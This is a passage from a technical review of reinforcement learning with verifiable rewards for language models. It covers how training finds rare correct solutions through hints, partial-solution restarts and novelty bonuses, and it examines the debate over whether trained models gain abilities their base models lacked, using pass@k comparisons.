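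Sundaram and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge, and it rated 63% of the generated questions as well posed but only 32.8% as having a fully correct answer. Much of the gain probably came from a change in how the student approached problems, as in Sheng and colleagues' replay of only 16 completions. Training the teacher didn't improve its own success on the hard problems.

Rewarding the teacher for questions of moderate difficulty, without measuring progress on the hard problems, worked less well. It produced more correct answers (55%) but much less varied questions, and students of one of the three teachers made little or no progress. The generated questions achieved 50% to 75% of the gain from ordinary MATH training problems. SOAR also takes a lot of compute, because each of up to 200 teacher updates requires training several students.

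*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites the hard problems in simpler forms, then adjusts the difficulty as the model improves. It reports that up to 18.9% of hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods, including SOAR. The figures for earlier methods come from other papers, so differences in models and problems may account for part of the gap.

For some tasks, a program can generate problems at any chosen difficulty and check the answers. Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, use such programs to keep producing problems that the model can solve only some of the time. They score a problem with s hits in n completions as

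1 − s/n if there is at least one hit, and 0 otherwise.

The average score is pass@n − p, where n is the number of completions and p is the pass rate. With eight completions, the score is highest at a pass rate of about 0.26, so the method favours somewhat harder problems than one that aims for a pass rate of 0.5. The method makes small changes to the settings that produce high-scoring problems and also tries random settings. A problem scores zero if every completion fails, but the search can return to similar problems once the model has improved on their neighbours.

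On the DICE task, the method scored 71.8 after long training, while the baselines had stopped improving at 33.3. Unlike SOAR, it needs a hand-written generator for each task, but its answers are correct by construction.

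## Starting points, hints and search when sampling finds nothing

A developer who has no suitable easier task can keep the hard one and change where the model starts or how it samples. The model can start partway through a solution, work from a hint, or search for ideas it hasn't tried.

Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3 once the earlier ones are right. Its pass rate is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006, so it needs about 170,000 completions on average to produce one correct solution. If the prompt already contains the first six steps, the pass rate for the remaining four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.008, and the average falls to about 120 completions.

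Suppose that training from this starting point raises the probability of each of the last four steps to 0.95. Without help, the model must still get the first six steps right at 0.3 each, but if it does, it usually finishes. Its unaided pass rate is now 0.3⁶ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.0006, roughly 100 times the original rate. With only five steps supplied, the pass rate is 24%, so training can move the starting point back one step at a time. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that on some tasks the number of samples this backward order needs grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, while ordinary training needs exponentially many.

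If the model gives one of the first six steps a probability of zero, its unaided pass rate stays at zero even after it learns the ending, unless training on the ending also changes how it begins.

### Guiding the model with part of a known solution

*POPE* (Privileged On-Policy Exploration; Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses human-written solutions as starting points. "Privileged" refers to information the model has only during training, and "on-policy" means the model still writes the completions it learns from.

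To build a set of hard problems, Qu and colleagues took candidates from three mathematics collections and kept those that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts. They allowed 32,000 tokens per completion so that a problem wouldn't count as hard just because the model ran out of space. As with other sets chosen this way, the true pass rates weren't all zero. The untrained model later averaged 0.57% on a single attempt and had a pass@16 of 7.4%.

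For each problem, one method cuts the known solution at a few evenly spaced points and has the model continue from each cut. It keeps the shortest opening that leads to at least one correct answer. If none does, it uses a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. A longer opening would produce more correct answers but leave less of the problem for the model to learn.

Half the training prompts were the original problems, and the other half were the same problems with the partial solution added and an instruction to study it and continue. GRPO drew eight completions per prompt and rewarded correct answers as usual. Because the partial solution is part of the prompt, the model never trains to reproduce it. At first, most correct answers come from the prompts with partial solutions, and the original prompts contribute more as their pass rate rises.

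The table shows results without guidance. The hard problems are the ones used in training, while AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 are separate competitions.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| GRPO on 256 hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| POPE on the same problems | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
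| GRPO with 256 easy problems added | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| POPE with 256 easy problems added | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| GRPO with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| POPE with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Ordinary GRPO learned many of the hard problems, which confirms that sampling could find correct answers to them. POPE's advantage is clearest in pass@16, where it solved about ten more problems per hundred.

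Guidance mattered most when the training set also contained easy problems. Adding 1,000 easy problems cut GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on the hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%, but POPE's fell only from 15.5% to 14.0%. Qu and colleagues attribute GRPO's drop to ray interference, in which training keeps improving performance on prompts that already earn rewards and hinders progress on the others. In a test with two problems, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one. The hard problems also made up a smaller share of the larger training sets, which may explain some of the drop. On the star graphs, by contrast, easier examples helped because they required the same search procedure as the hard task.

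Qu and colleagues also tried three ways of encouraging exploration without using a solution, but none made more hard problems solvable than ordinary GRPO did. A bonus for uncertain token choices and looser limits on the size of updates made the model's output increasingly random. Training directly for pass@k gave worse results than ordinary training.

### Why not simply imitate the solution?

The same human solutions worked poorly for supervised fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on complete solutions, the model solved 2.0% of the hard problems on a single attempt, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. Fine-tuning instead on POPE's partial solutions, each with a correct ending written by the model, gave 5.1% on the hard problems and 38.1% on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning starting from this second fine-tuned model solved barely more of the hard problems than ordinary GRPO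 did.

Qu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in style. People write finished solutions, while a reasoning model tries ideas, checks them and backtracks. Fine-tuning for several epochs made the model memorise the solutions and left little variety for later training. Stopping early avoided memorisation, but the model could not reliably write in either style. With guidance, the model reads the solution but continues in its own style.

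This comparison covers a few hundred human solutions, so it doesn't rule out imitation in general. Qu and colleagues suggest that a model may have to learn from a solution directly if it lacks the knowledge to use a partial one.

### How guided practice helps on the unaided prompt

A model could learn to finish other people's solutions without getting better at starting its own. Qu and colleagues propose that the model's tendency to backtrack prevents this. When a guided completion returns to an earlier step, the model trains from a position close to the original prompt. Later, without guidance, it only has to reach a similar position, because it has already learned to continue from there.

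To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning the partial solution. Training with this instruction improved results on the guided prompts but lowered pass@32 on the original ones. The experiment supports the explanation and also shows that a model can become dependent on its hints.

Setlur and colleagues observed the transfer to the original prompt in a stricter setting, where training included only prompts with a partial solution. Accuracy rose first with partial solutions about as long as those used in training, then with shorter ones, and finally on the original prompt alone. When training used only very long partial solutions, accuracy on the original prompt took much longer to rise, though it had improved somewhat after 800 steps.

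During training on one problem, the model moved away from the strategy it was most often given. More than half of the openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, as did about 90% of the model's completions at first. The share of completions mentioning it then fell steadily, while a rarer approach based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in under 2% of completions, became more common. The model's answers to the original prompt changed in the same way.

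A fixed opening also gives the model too much help as it improves. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, adjusts the opening's length during training to keep the success rate near 50%, where mixed groups are most informative. Harder problems get slightly longer openings. Over roughly the last fifth of training, the maximum length shrinks to zero, so the model practises without help. With the same training compute, the method achieved 2.1 times GRPO's accuracy on held-out problems for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 1.6 times for one with 1.7 billion. This compute excludes the initial measurements used to set the lengths.

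### Using the model's own rare successes

The base model can supply the opening itself, without a person or a stronger model. Setlur and colleagues' method, PrefixRL, first samples from the base model until it has one correct completion for every problem. It cuts each completion at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, then trains on the problems with these openings attached, together with the original problems.

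A long search can be run once and its result reused, whereas ordinary training would have to find the rare completion again. This adds no outside solution, and the search never ends if p, the model's chance of sampling a correct completion, is zero. Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed 512 times, but further sampling eventually solved them.

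PrefixRL needed about half as much compute, including the initial search, to reach the same training reward as fine-tuning on the same correct completions and then running reinforcement learning. Its final accuracy on the original training problems was also higher, by 45 percentage points for Llama and 30 points for a Qwen model. Openings written by the Qwen model worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own. When PrefixRL uses openings from another model, it brings in outside information, as POPE does.

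### Choosing where to restart

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ask which starting points give the least noisy update for a fixed number of completions. A starting point, or state, is a prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Let d be the relative frequency with which the model reaches a state, and σ the standard deviation of the reward when it continues from there. If the chance of success from the state is p, σ is √(p(1 − p)).

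Suppose training picks states with probabilities μ and multiplies each update by d/μ to correct for the choice. If updates from all states are otherwise about the same size, the part of the variance that depends on μ is the sum of d²σ²/μ. This sum is smallest when

μ is proportional to d × σ.

Up to a constant, the correction d/μ then equals 1/σ, which resembles GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The rule favours states that the model often reaches and from which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. As the model masters the end of a task, the rule favours states closer to the beginning.

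By itself, this rule doesn't search for rare answers. In the ten-step example, the original prompt has a σ of 0.0024. After six correct steps, σ is 0.09, but the model gets that far in only 0.07% of attempts, so d × σ is about 0.00007. The exact rule would therefore choose the original prompt 37 times as often as the later starting point.

The practical method, VSR, departs from the rule in ways that help on hard prompts. It keeps a store of openings from recent successful completions and, in the mathematics experiments, starts half of each batch from them. It estimates the chance of success from an opening as

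(1 − a) × (the prompt's measured pass rate) + a,

where a is the fraction of the completion that the opening covers. On a prompt with a pass rate near zero, the estimate is 50% at the midpoint, so VSR restarts there most often. When Wang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model continue from partial solutions to 1,000 hard problems, its average success rate did rise roughly in a straight line. Single problems can behave differently. In five examples from Setlur and colleagues, accuracy stayed near zero until the opening contained a key idea, then jumped.

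If the model never succeeds, a store of its successes starts empty, so for mathematics Wang and colleagues filled the store with openings from correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The trained model's own successes gradually replaced them. A control run drew openings evenly from a fixed pool of DeepSeek-R1's solutions and never added the trained model's own. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

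| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 15.7% |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's complete solutions | 6.9% |
| GRPO | 15.4% |
| Reinforce-Ada, which moves completions between prompts | 15.0% |
| Fixed pool of DeepSeek-R1 openings | 17.1% |
| VSR | 19.1% |

Borrowing openings from a fixed pool gave 1.7 points of VSR's 3.7-point gain over GRPO. The other two points could come from the scoring rule, the updated store or, because each result is from a single run, chance. Most of that two-point difference came from MATH-500, where VSR scored 54.0% and the fixed pool 43.7%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, VSR averaged 37.6%, barely above the untrained model's 37.2%.

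VSR worked better on BabyAI, a simulated world in which an agent follows instructions such as fetching a key. Here the store held only the model's own successes, so the method added no outside information. Training with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO for tasks with many actions, raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 14.1% to 30.4%, and adding VSR raised it to 47.6%. Choosing stored openings at random still gave 46.1%, so most of the gain came from restarting partway through successful attempts. Success reached only 36.7% when the store stayed fixed.

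### Failed attempts get harder to rescue

VSR discards openings from failed attempts. Wang and colleagues tested this choice by restarting failed and successful attempts at the same problems from three positions and sampling a group of new endings from each.

| Position of the restart | Success rate after a failed opening | Groups with no hit, failed opening | Groups with no hit, successful opening |
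|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 39.6% | 26% | 0% |
| Middle | 26.0% | 42% | 2% |
| Late | 13.0% | 62% | 4% |

The longer a failed attempt runs, the more likely it is to contain a mistake that the model won't undo. Some late openings were still useful, since 36% of the groups sampled from them contained both correct and failed attempts. But based on these figures, restarting early seems the better way to save a failed attempt with a new ending.

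*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports the same tendency on problems that a model nearly always solves. Accuracy tends to fall towards zero as the model continues from longer openings of a failed attempt. The method makes these problems harder by choosing openings from which the model succeeds about half the time.

Both results come from problems that the model can sometimes solve. On a zero-support prompt, the model fails from every starting point taken from its own attempts, because if it could continue correctly from one of them, it could also have written the whole correct completion from the prompt alone.

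### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger model's complete solutions. In the ten-step example, this would directly raise the probability of the first six steps, whereas a model that starts after them has to learn them by transfer. Distillation can therefore make solutions that the model would practically never sample likely enough to appear in practice. If distillation comes before reinforcement learning, the distilled model can also serve as the reference policy, so the Boltzmann target includes the new solutions.

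Imitation can lower accuracy. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's solutions reduced its average accuracy from 15.7% to 6.9%. Style may again be part of the reason. Length may be too, because DeepSeek-R1 tends to write much longer solutions than the Llama model does.

The amount and variety of data also matter. Before their experiments, Setlur and colleagues distilled their Llama model on OpenThoughts3, a public collection of reasoning examples, because the original model didn't reason at length. Further fine-tuning on one correct solution for each of their 1,000 hard problems then made the model's token choices much less varied. This raised single-attempt accuracy at first, but pass@64 fell after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues expect that a much larger set of solutions would be needed to avoid this.

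Adding outside solutions directly to reinforcement learning makes importance weights extreme, because the model would rarely have written those solutions itself. In Setlur and colleagues' tests of this approach, gradients were noisier than with PrefixRL and spiked in size, even with capped weights. Qu and colleagues couldn't get LUFFY, a method that treats an outside solution as one of the group's completions, to train stably on human solutions to their hard problems. POPE, PrefixRL and VSR avoid this problem because they compute updates only from tokens that the current model writes.

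### Rewarding unfamiliar attempts

When no solution is available, training can reward the model for trying something different. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure difference with the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it reads or writes each token. They average these over a completion and compress the result to a vector h of 512 numbers. The novelty of a completion is

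hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of hⱼhⱼᵀ over the completions in the comparison.

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. The formula gives a high score to a vector that points in a direction the other completions rarely use. With λ = 1 and vectors of length 1, a completion in a new direction scores 1, and one that points the same way as nine earlier completions scores 1/10.

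Tuyls and colleagues first used the score without training. They sampled a large pool of completions and sent only a varied subset to the verifier. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this made checking over 50% more efficient on four sets of mathematics and programming tasks. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their hidden states represent the completions poorly. Selection reduces the number of completions to check but not the number to generate, and it can't find a correct answer that isn't in the pool.

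In training, each completion's reward included the novelty score, which compared that completion with the others in its group. This gives GRPO a signal even when every completion fails, because more unusual failures get higher rewards. The score doesn't measure how close a failure came to a correct answer, so it helps only if moving away from common failures leads the model towards a success.

After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved as many AIME 2024 problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO-trained model did in 256. At large k, its pass@k matched or exceeded the base model's, while the GRPO-trained model's fell below the base model's. Its completions were less likely under the base model than the GRPO-trained model's were, so training had moved it towards answers that the base model rarely gives. These results are for ordinary training sets and don't establish that novelty can produce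 a first correct answer on a set like POPE's.

Another version changes the token probabilities during generation to steer each new completion away from earlier ones. On 200 of the hardest solvable MATH problems, it solved fewer problems than ordinary sampling at small budgets, but more once the budget passed about 500 to 600 completions. All three versions redirect the search without adding outside information.

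### Training a second model to search

Labiad and colleagues train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to suggest ideas to a larger one, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For each problem, the small model lists up to ten concepts, such as a substitution to try or a theorem that may apply. The larger model then writes 128 answers, divided about equally among the concepts.

Only the small model is trained. For each problem it writes eight lists of concepts, and the reward for a list is the success rate of its best concept. A reward of 1 for any correct answer gave less information about how good a list was. After 200 training steps, Labiad and colleagues tested the method on their 1,000 problems for which none of the first 128 samples had been correct.

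| Hints given to the 32-billion-parameter model | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 19.0% |
| Ten general hints, the same for every problem | 0.32% | 22.6% |
| Concepts from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model | 0.77% | 28.9% |
| Concepts from the untrained 32-billion-parameter model | 0.82% | 33.8% |
| Concepts from the trained 7-billion-parameter model | 2.18% | 39.2% |

Giving each problem the trained model's concepts for a different problem yielded a pass@128 of only 23.9%, so most of the gain depends on hints that fit the problem. Variety also raised pass@128, from 22.7% with one concept per problem to 39.8% with ten, using 128 answers per problem in both cases.

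One good concept hint can make up for several bad ones. Suppose the unaided pass rate is 0.002, nine concepts halve it, and the tenth raises it to 0.05. Dividing 128 sampled answers equally among the ten gives a 54% chance of at least one correct answer, compared with 23% without hints.

A judge found that only 0.44% of the concepts gave away the answer. The concepts also helped Llama-3.3-70B, which had no part in the training, raising its pass@128 on the same problems from 26.2% to 34.3%.

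The small model learned from checked answers to almost 11,000 other problems, but it isn't given a solution to the current one. Like the novelty bonus, it redirects the search. A hint can still let the model sample an answer that the original prompt excludes, by making a necessary token likely enough to survive top-p decoding. Hints don't help if the solution needs knowledge that neither model has.

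Training takes a lot of compute because scoring eight lists requires 1,024 answers from the larger model and as many calls to a judge. Once trained, the small model adds less than 0.3% to the compute needed to generate 128 answers.

Labiad and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to answer the problems itself. It solved 16.3% of the test problems on a single attempt, far more than the larger model did with hints, but its pass@128 was only 24.7%. Direct training is therefore better for answering reliably but worse than hints for finding at least one correct answer. Combining the two would mean using hints to find answers, then training a model on those answers without showing it the hints. The answers could be very unlikely under the original prompt, so the off-policy mismatch would return.

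## Do trained models solve problems their base models could not?

Labiad and colleagues trained a small model to answer hard problems directly. It beat a larger model with hints on a single attempt but solved fewer problems in 128 attempts. Researchers see a similar pattern when they compare RLVR-trained models with their own base models, but they disagree about what it means. Some conclude that training only makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent. Others argue that training produces new reasoning that the usual measurements don't detect.

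### Where the curves cross

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared trained models with their base models at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Public projects had already trained versions of these models, mostly with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. Yue and colleagues also tested programming models and a model for mathematics problems that include images. Each trained model and its base model got the same prompt, without worked examples.

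The trained models scored higher on a single attempt. As the number of attempts, k, grew, the base models' pass@k rose faster and overtook that of the trained models, usually between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. The percentages they report for one trained model correspond to these numbers of problems:

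| Solved by | AIME 2024, 1,024 attempts | MATH-500, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 19 | 462 |
| Only the base model | 4 | 18 |
| Only the trained model | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 7 | 15 |

The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained a base model separately with six algorithms, and each time the trained model's single-attempt accuracy was 43 to 44 points below the base model's pass@256. Longer training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. When they raised the trained model's decoding temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it recovered only part of the drop.

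Distillation, by contrast, did produce a gain at every k for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, so the test can detect improvement over a base model.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already generate the trained models' reasoning paths. Part of their evidence is perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had perplexities under the base model as low as those of the base model's own more typical solutions.

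Perplexity is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves. Suppose the base model gives every token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9. The perplexity is then 1.11, close to the minimum of 1, but the chance of sampling that exact solution is about 10⁻⁴⁶. The probabilities of many similar solutions might add up to a useful pass rate or to almost nothing, and perplexity doesn't distinguish the two cases.

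### How a solution can be both old and new

Training a model to match a Boltzmann target with β at about 0.087 would raise a problem's pass rate from 0.00001 to 0.5. This is pure reweighting, which makes every correct completion about 50,000 times as likely and leaves their proportions to one another unchanged. The base model could also have written every solution the trained model writes.

| Attempts | Chance that the base model succeeds | Chance that the trained model succeeds |
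|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 50% |
| 32 | 0.03% | Almost 100% |
| 1,024 | 1.0% | Almost 100% |
| 8,192 | 7.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | Almost 100% |

A user needs 100,000 attempts on average to get a correct answer from the base model, but only two from the trained model. At 5,000 tokens per attempt, that is 500 million tokens compared with 10,000. The user of the base model also needs a verifier to pick out the one correct answer, and verifiers are rarely available outside mathematics and programming.

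On 100 such problems, a researcher who stopped at 1,024 attempts per problem would see the base model solve about one and the trained model solve all of them. With a million attempts per problem, the researcher would find none that only the trained model could solve. Reweighting could explain the gain unless the base pass rate were exactly zero, which no finite number of failures can establish. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore uses a practical test. It counts a model's abilities as expanded if the model now solves problems it previously failed to solve with the same large number of attempts.

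*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes such large rises to better execution of familiar steps. In the earlier examples of 20-step solutions, raising each step's chance of success from 56% to 97% would raise the pass rate from 0.00001 to 0.5.

Much of the improvement on common benchmarks involves correct answers that were far less rare in the base model. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a model, without reference answers, towards a sharpened version of its own distribution, in which likely completions become even likelier. It matched the single-attempt accuracy of training with verified rewards. This can work only if the base model already favours correct solutions to many problems. But sharpening after GRPO raised accuracy further, so the two methods don't have identical effects.

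### Questions kept, gained and lost

The latest version of *The Invisible Leash* also uses a practical definition of support. It defines a model's empirical support as the set of questions for which the model produces at least one verified correct answer within a stated number of attempts. This differs from the mathematical definition given earlier.

The paper sorts questions by whether the base model, the trained model, both or neither solved them. The models had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 at each question in other subjects, except where noted. Several of the base models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions before RLVR began.

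| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
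| Open Vision Reasoner 7B (questions with images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Losses outnumbered gains for every model. Some gains and losses would appear even if training changed nothing, because two batches from the same model solve slightly different questions, but the two numbers should then be about equal. Chance is very unlikely to explain 36 gains against 163 losses, but it could explain 16 against 23 and 83 against 104.

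The kept questions include some of the largest practical improvements. On a hard graph-colouring task, the base model was right on 12% of single attempts and ProRL on 96%, though both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with a single attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%.

A trained model can seem to have gained a new ability when it has only learned to format its answers correctly. On several puzzles, the checking program often rejected the base model's answers because of their format, for example when it put spaces between the letters of a palindrome. *The Invisible Leash* clarified the instructions and accepted more formats before counting correct answers. ProRL still led the base model on three puzzle tasks up to the largest number of attempts tested, so formatting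 doesn't fully explain those gains.

Further training doesn't always cause losses. *The Invisible Leash* also compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions kept or increased the number of problems solved in 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model had higher single-attempt accuracy than the fine-tuned model (40.8% against 36.0%) but solved fewer questions in 256 attempts (55.2% against 66.9%).

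### More random tokens, less varied answers

*The Invisible Leash* also compared token entropy with answer entropy. Token entropy measures the model's uncertainty about each next token, and answer entropy measures how much the final answers to a mathematics question vary across 32 responses.

Answer entropy fell in every comparison. For ProRL, it fell from 1.30 to 0.66, roughly like going from 3.7 equally common answers to 1.9, while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. ProRL's token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52. Token entropy also rose while answer entropy fell in a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, but both fell in the AceReason and Skywork models. Keeping token choices random during training therefore doesn't guarantee a variety of answers.

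### Counting only valid reasoning

A model whose answers vary less also makes fewer lucky guesses, which can lower its pass@k when k is large. With 8,192 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, ProRL's base model solved 93.3% of the problems and the ProRL model solved 83.3%. Random guessing with the same number of attempts would probably have solved all 30, so part of the base model's lead at this k may come from its more varied guesses.

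*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO. An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek judged each piece of reasoning several times, and they checked some of its verdicts on hard problems by hand. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one. When the reasoning also had to be valid, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024.

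They also explain how a verifier that checks only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 10% of completions reason correctly, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. In a large group, GRPO then gives correct reasoning an average advantage of +1.87 and flawed reasoning −0.21, so correct reasoning becomes more common. But half of the right answers come from flawed reasoning, and GRPO gives all completions with the right answer the same advantage of +2.13, whether or not their reasoning is correct.

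In Wen and colleagues' own training run, the share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose from the start. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

The advantage didn't appear on MATH-500 or AMC 2023, where the base model needed only a few attempts to produce valid solutions. The trained model also showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to Minerva's many physics questions and free-form answers, which differ from DAPO's training problems.

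The judge may also favour the trained model's style. It required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so it could reject a short solution for skipping a step that a longer one spells out. *The Invisible Leash* reports that DAPO training increased the average response length from 1,426 to 4,989 tokens.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand the models' reasoning on questions that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model did so for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' findings, because a base model can reach most of its right answers through bad reasoning and still occasionally write a valid solution.

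Programming is a better test because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of test cases by luck. Yue and colleagues found that the curves cross there too. In *The Invisible Leash*, the first version of ProRL gained 10 questions and lost 21 on LiveCodeBench v5, and gained 5 and lost 13 on another set of coding tasks. So although lucky answers can inflate the base model's results in mathematics, they don't account for all the losses.

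### How many attempts are enough?

Zhang and Zhang found that trained models had higher pass@k than their base model at every k tested, up to 32. The table gives pass@k on the study's five mathematics benchmarks for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from one training run per method.

| Attempts | Base model | GRPO | GGPO | GGPO's lead over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.24% | 42.55% | 46.60% | 27.4 points |
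| 4 | 38.57% | 56.10% | 60.91% | 22.3 points |
| 8 | 47.43% | 61.38% | 66.22% | 18.8 points |
| 16 | 55.43% | 65.74% | 70.46% | 15.0 points |
| 32 | 62.68% | 69.39% | 73.90% | 11.2 points |

The trained models are clearly better at up to 32 attempts, but it is less certain that they would stay ahead at larger k. GGPO's lead over the base model shrank by 3.8 points between 16 and 32 attempts. If it kept shrinking at that rate with every doubling, the base model would catch up with GGPO at around 250 attempts and with GRPO at around 120. These are rough estimates, since the rate may well change.

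Zhou found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO fell behind its base model between 64 and 256 attempts per problem. On Omni-MATH, the trained model solved 60.8% of problems within 64 attempts and the base model solved 57.8%. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 68.3% and the base model 69.1%. That 0.8-point gap is about the size of the variation between training runs. Zhou's version of GRPO that protects rarely solved prompts reached 73.0% at 256 attempts, so a trained model can stay ahead of its base.

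Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers found improvements over its base model at up to 1,024 attempts and a persistent lead on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6. *The Invisible Leash* tested the 7-billion-parameter AceReason model and its base on the same benchmark with 2,048 attempts each and found almost equal scores, 63.4% for AceReason and 64.1% for the base.

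Zhang and Zhang also split the 500 problems of MATH-500 by how often the base model had solved them in 32 attempts. It had solved 410 at least once but no more than three quarters of the time, and 63 not at all. The other 27 soon became easy for every method. Of the trained models, GGPO solved the largest share of the 63 when given 32 attempts at each. But a model that fails 32 times could still have a pass rate of up to about 9%, and the base model would probably have solved some of them too in a new batch of attempts. The results show that trained models can solve problems that the base model rarely solves, but not whether any of those problems were impossible for the base model.

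### Longer training and better-chosen problems

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is the best-known attempt to show that longer training produces new abilities. Its developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics, logic puzzles and other tasks, and periodically reset the reference policy to keep exploration going. They argued that earlier studies had trained too briefly and mostly on mathematics, which base models already knew well. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers reported new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged losses in pass@k. Four of the developers later co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*.

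The results support part of their argument. Newly solved questions made up 3.6% of the second version's successes outside mathematics and 0.7% in mathematics. But the second version gained 12 more questions than the first and also lost 12 more, so the net loss stayed at 127.

In another run, *The Invisible Leash* followed a model of the same size through 300 steps of DAPO. At step 30, the model solved 13 OlympiadBench questions that its base model had not, and failed 22 that its base model had solved. By step 300, the gains had fallen to 5 and the losses had risen to 61. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, gains exceeded losses at some intermediate checkpoints but not at the end.

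Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, propose that pass@256 can fall because training continues on problems the model already solves fairly often. A problem with a pass rate of 1/8 is practically certain to yield a correct answer in 256 attempts. Further training on it can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it still changes the network and can make rare solutions to other problems rarer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 passes. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average single-attempt accuracy on two other benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

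They then looked at problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, but more previously solvable problems became unsolved later. Resampling alone would move some problems in both directions, so a second experiment is more convincing. When Yuan and colleagues trained only on problems whose eight completions had all failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their algorithm gives failures a reward of −1 and doesn't subtract the group's average, so training still lowers the probability of the wrong answers when a whole group fails.

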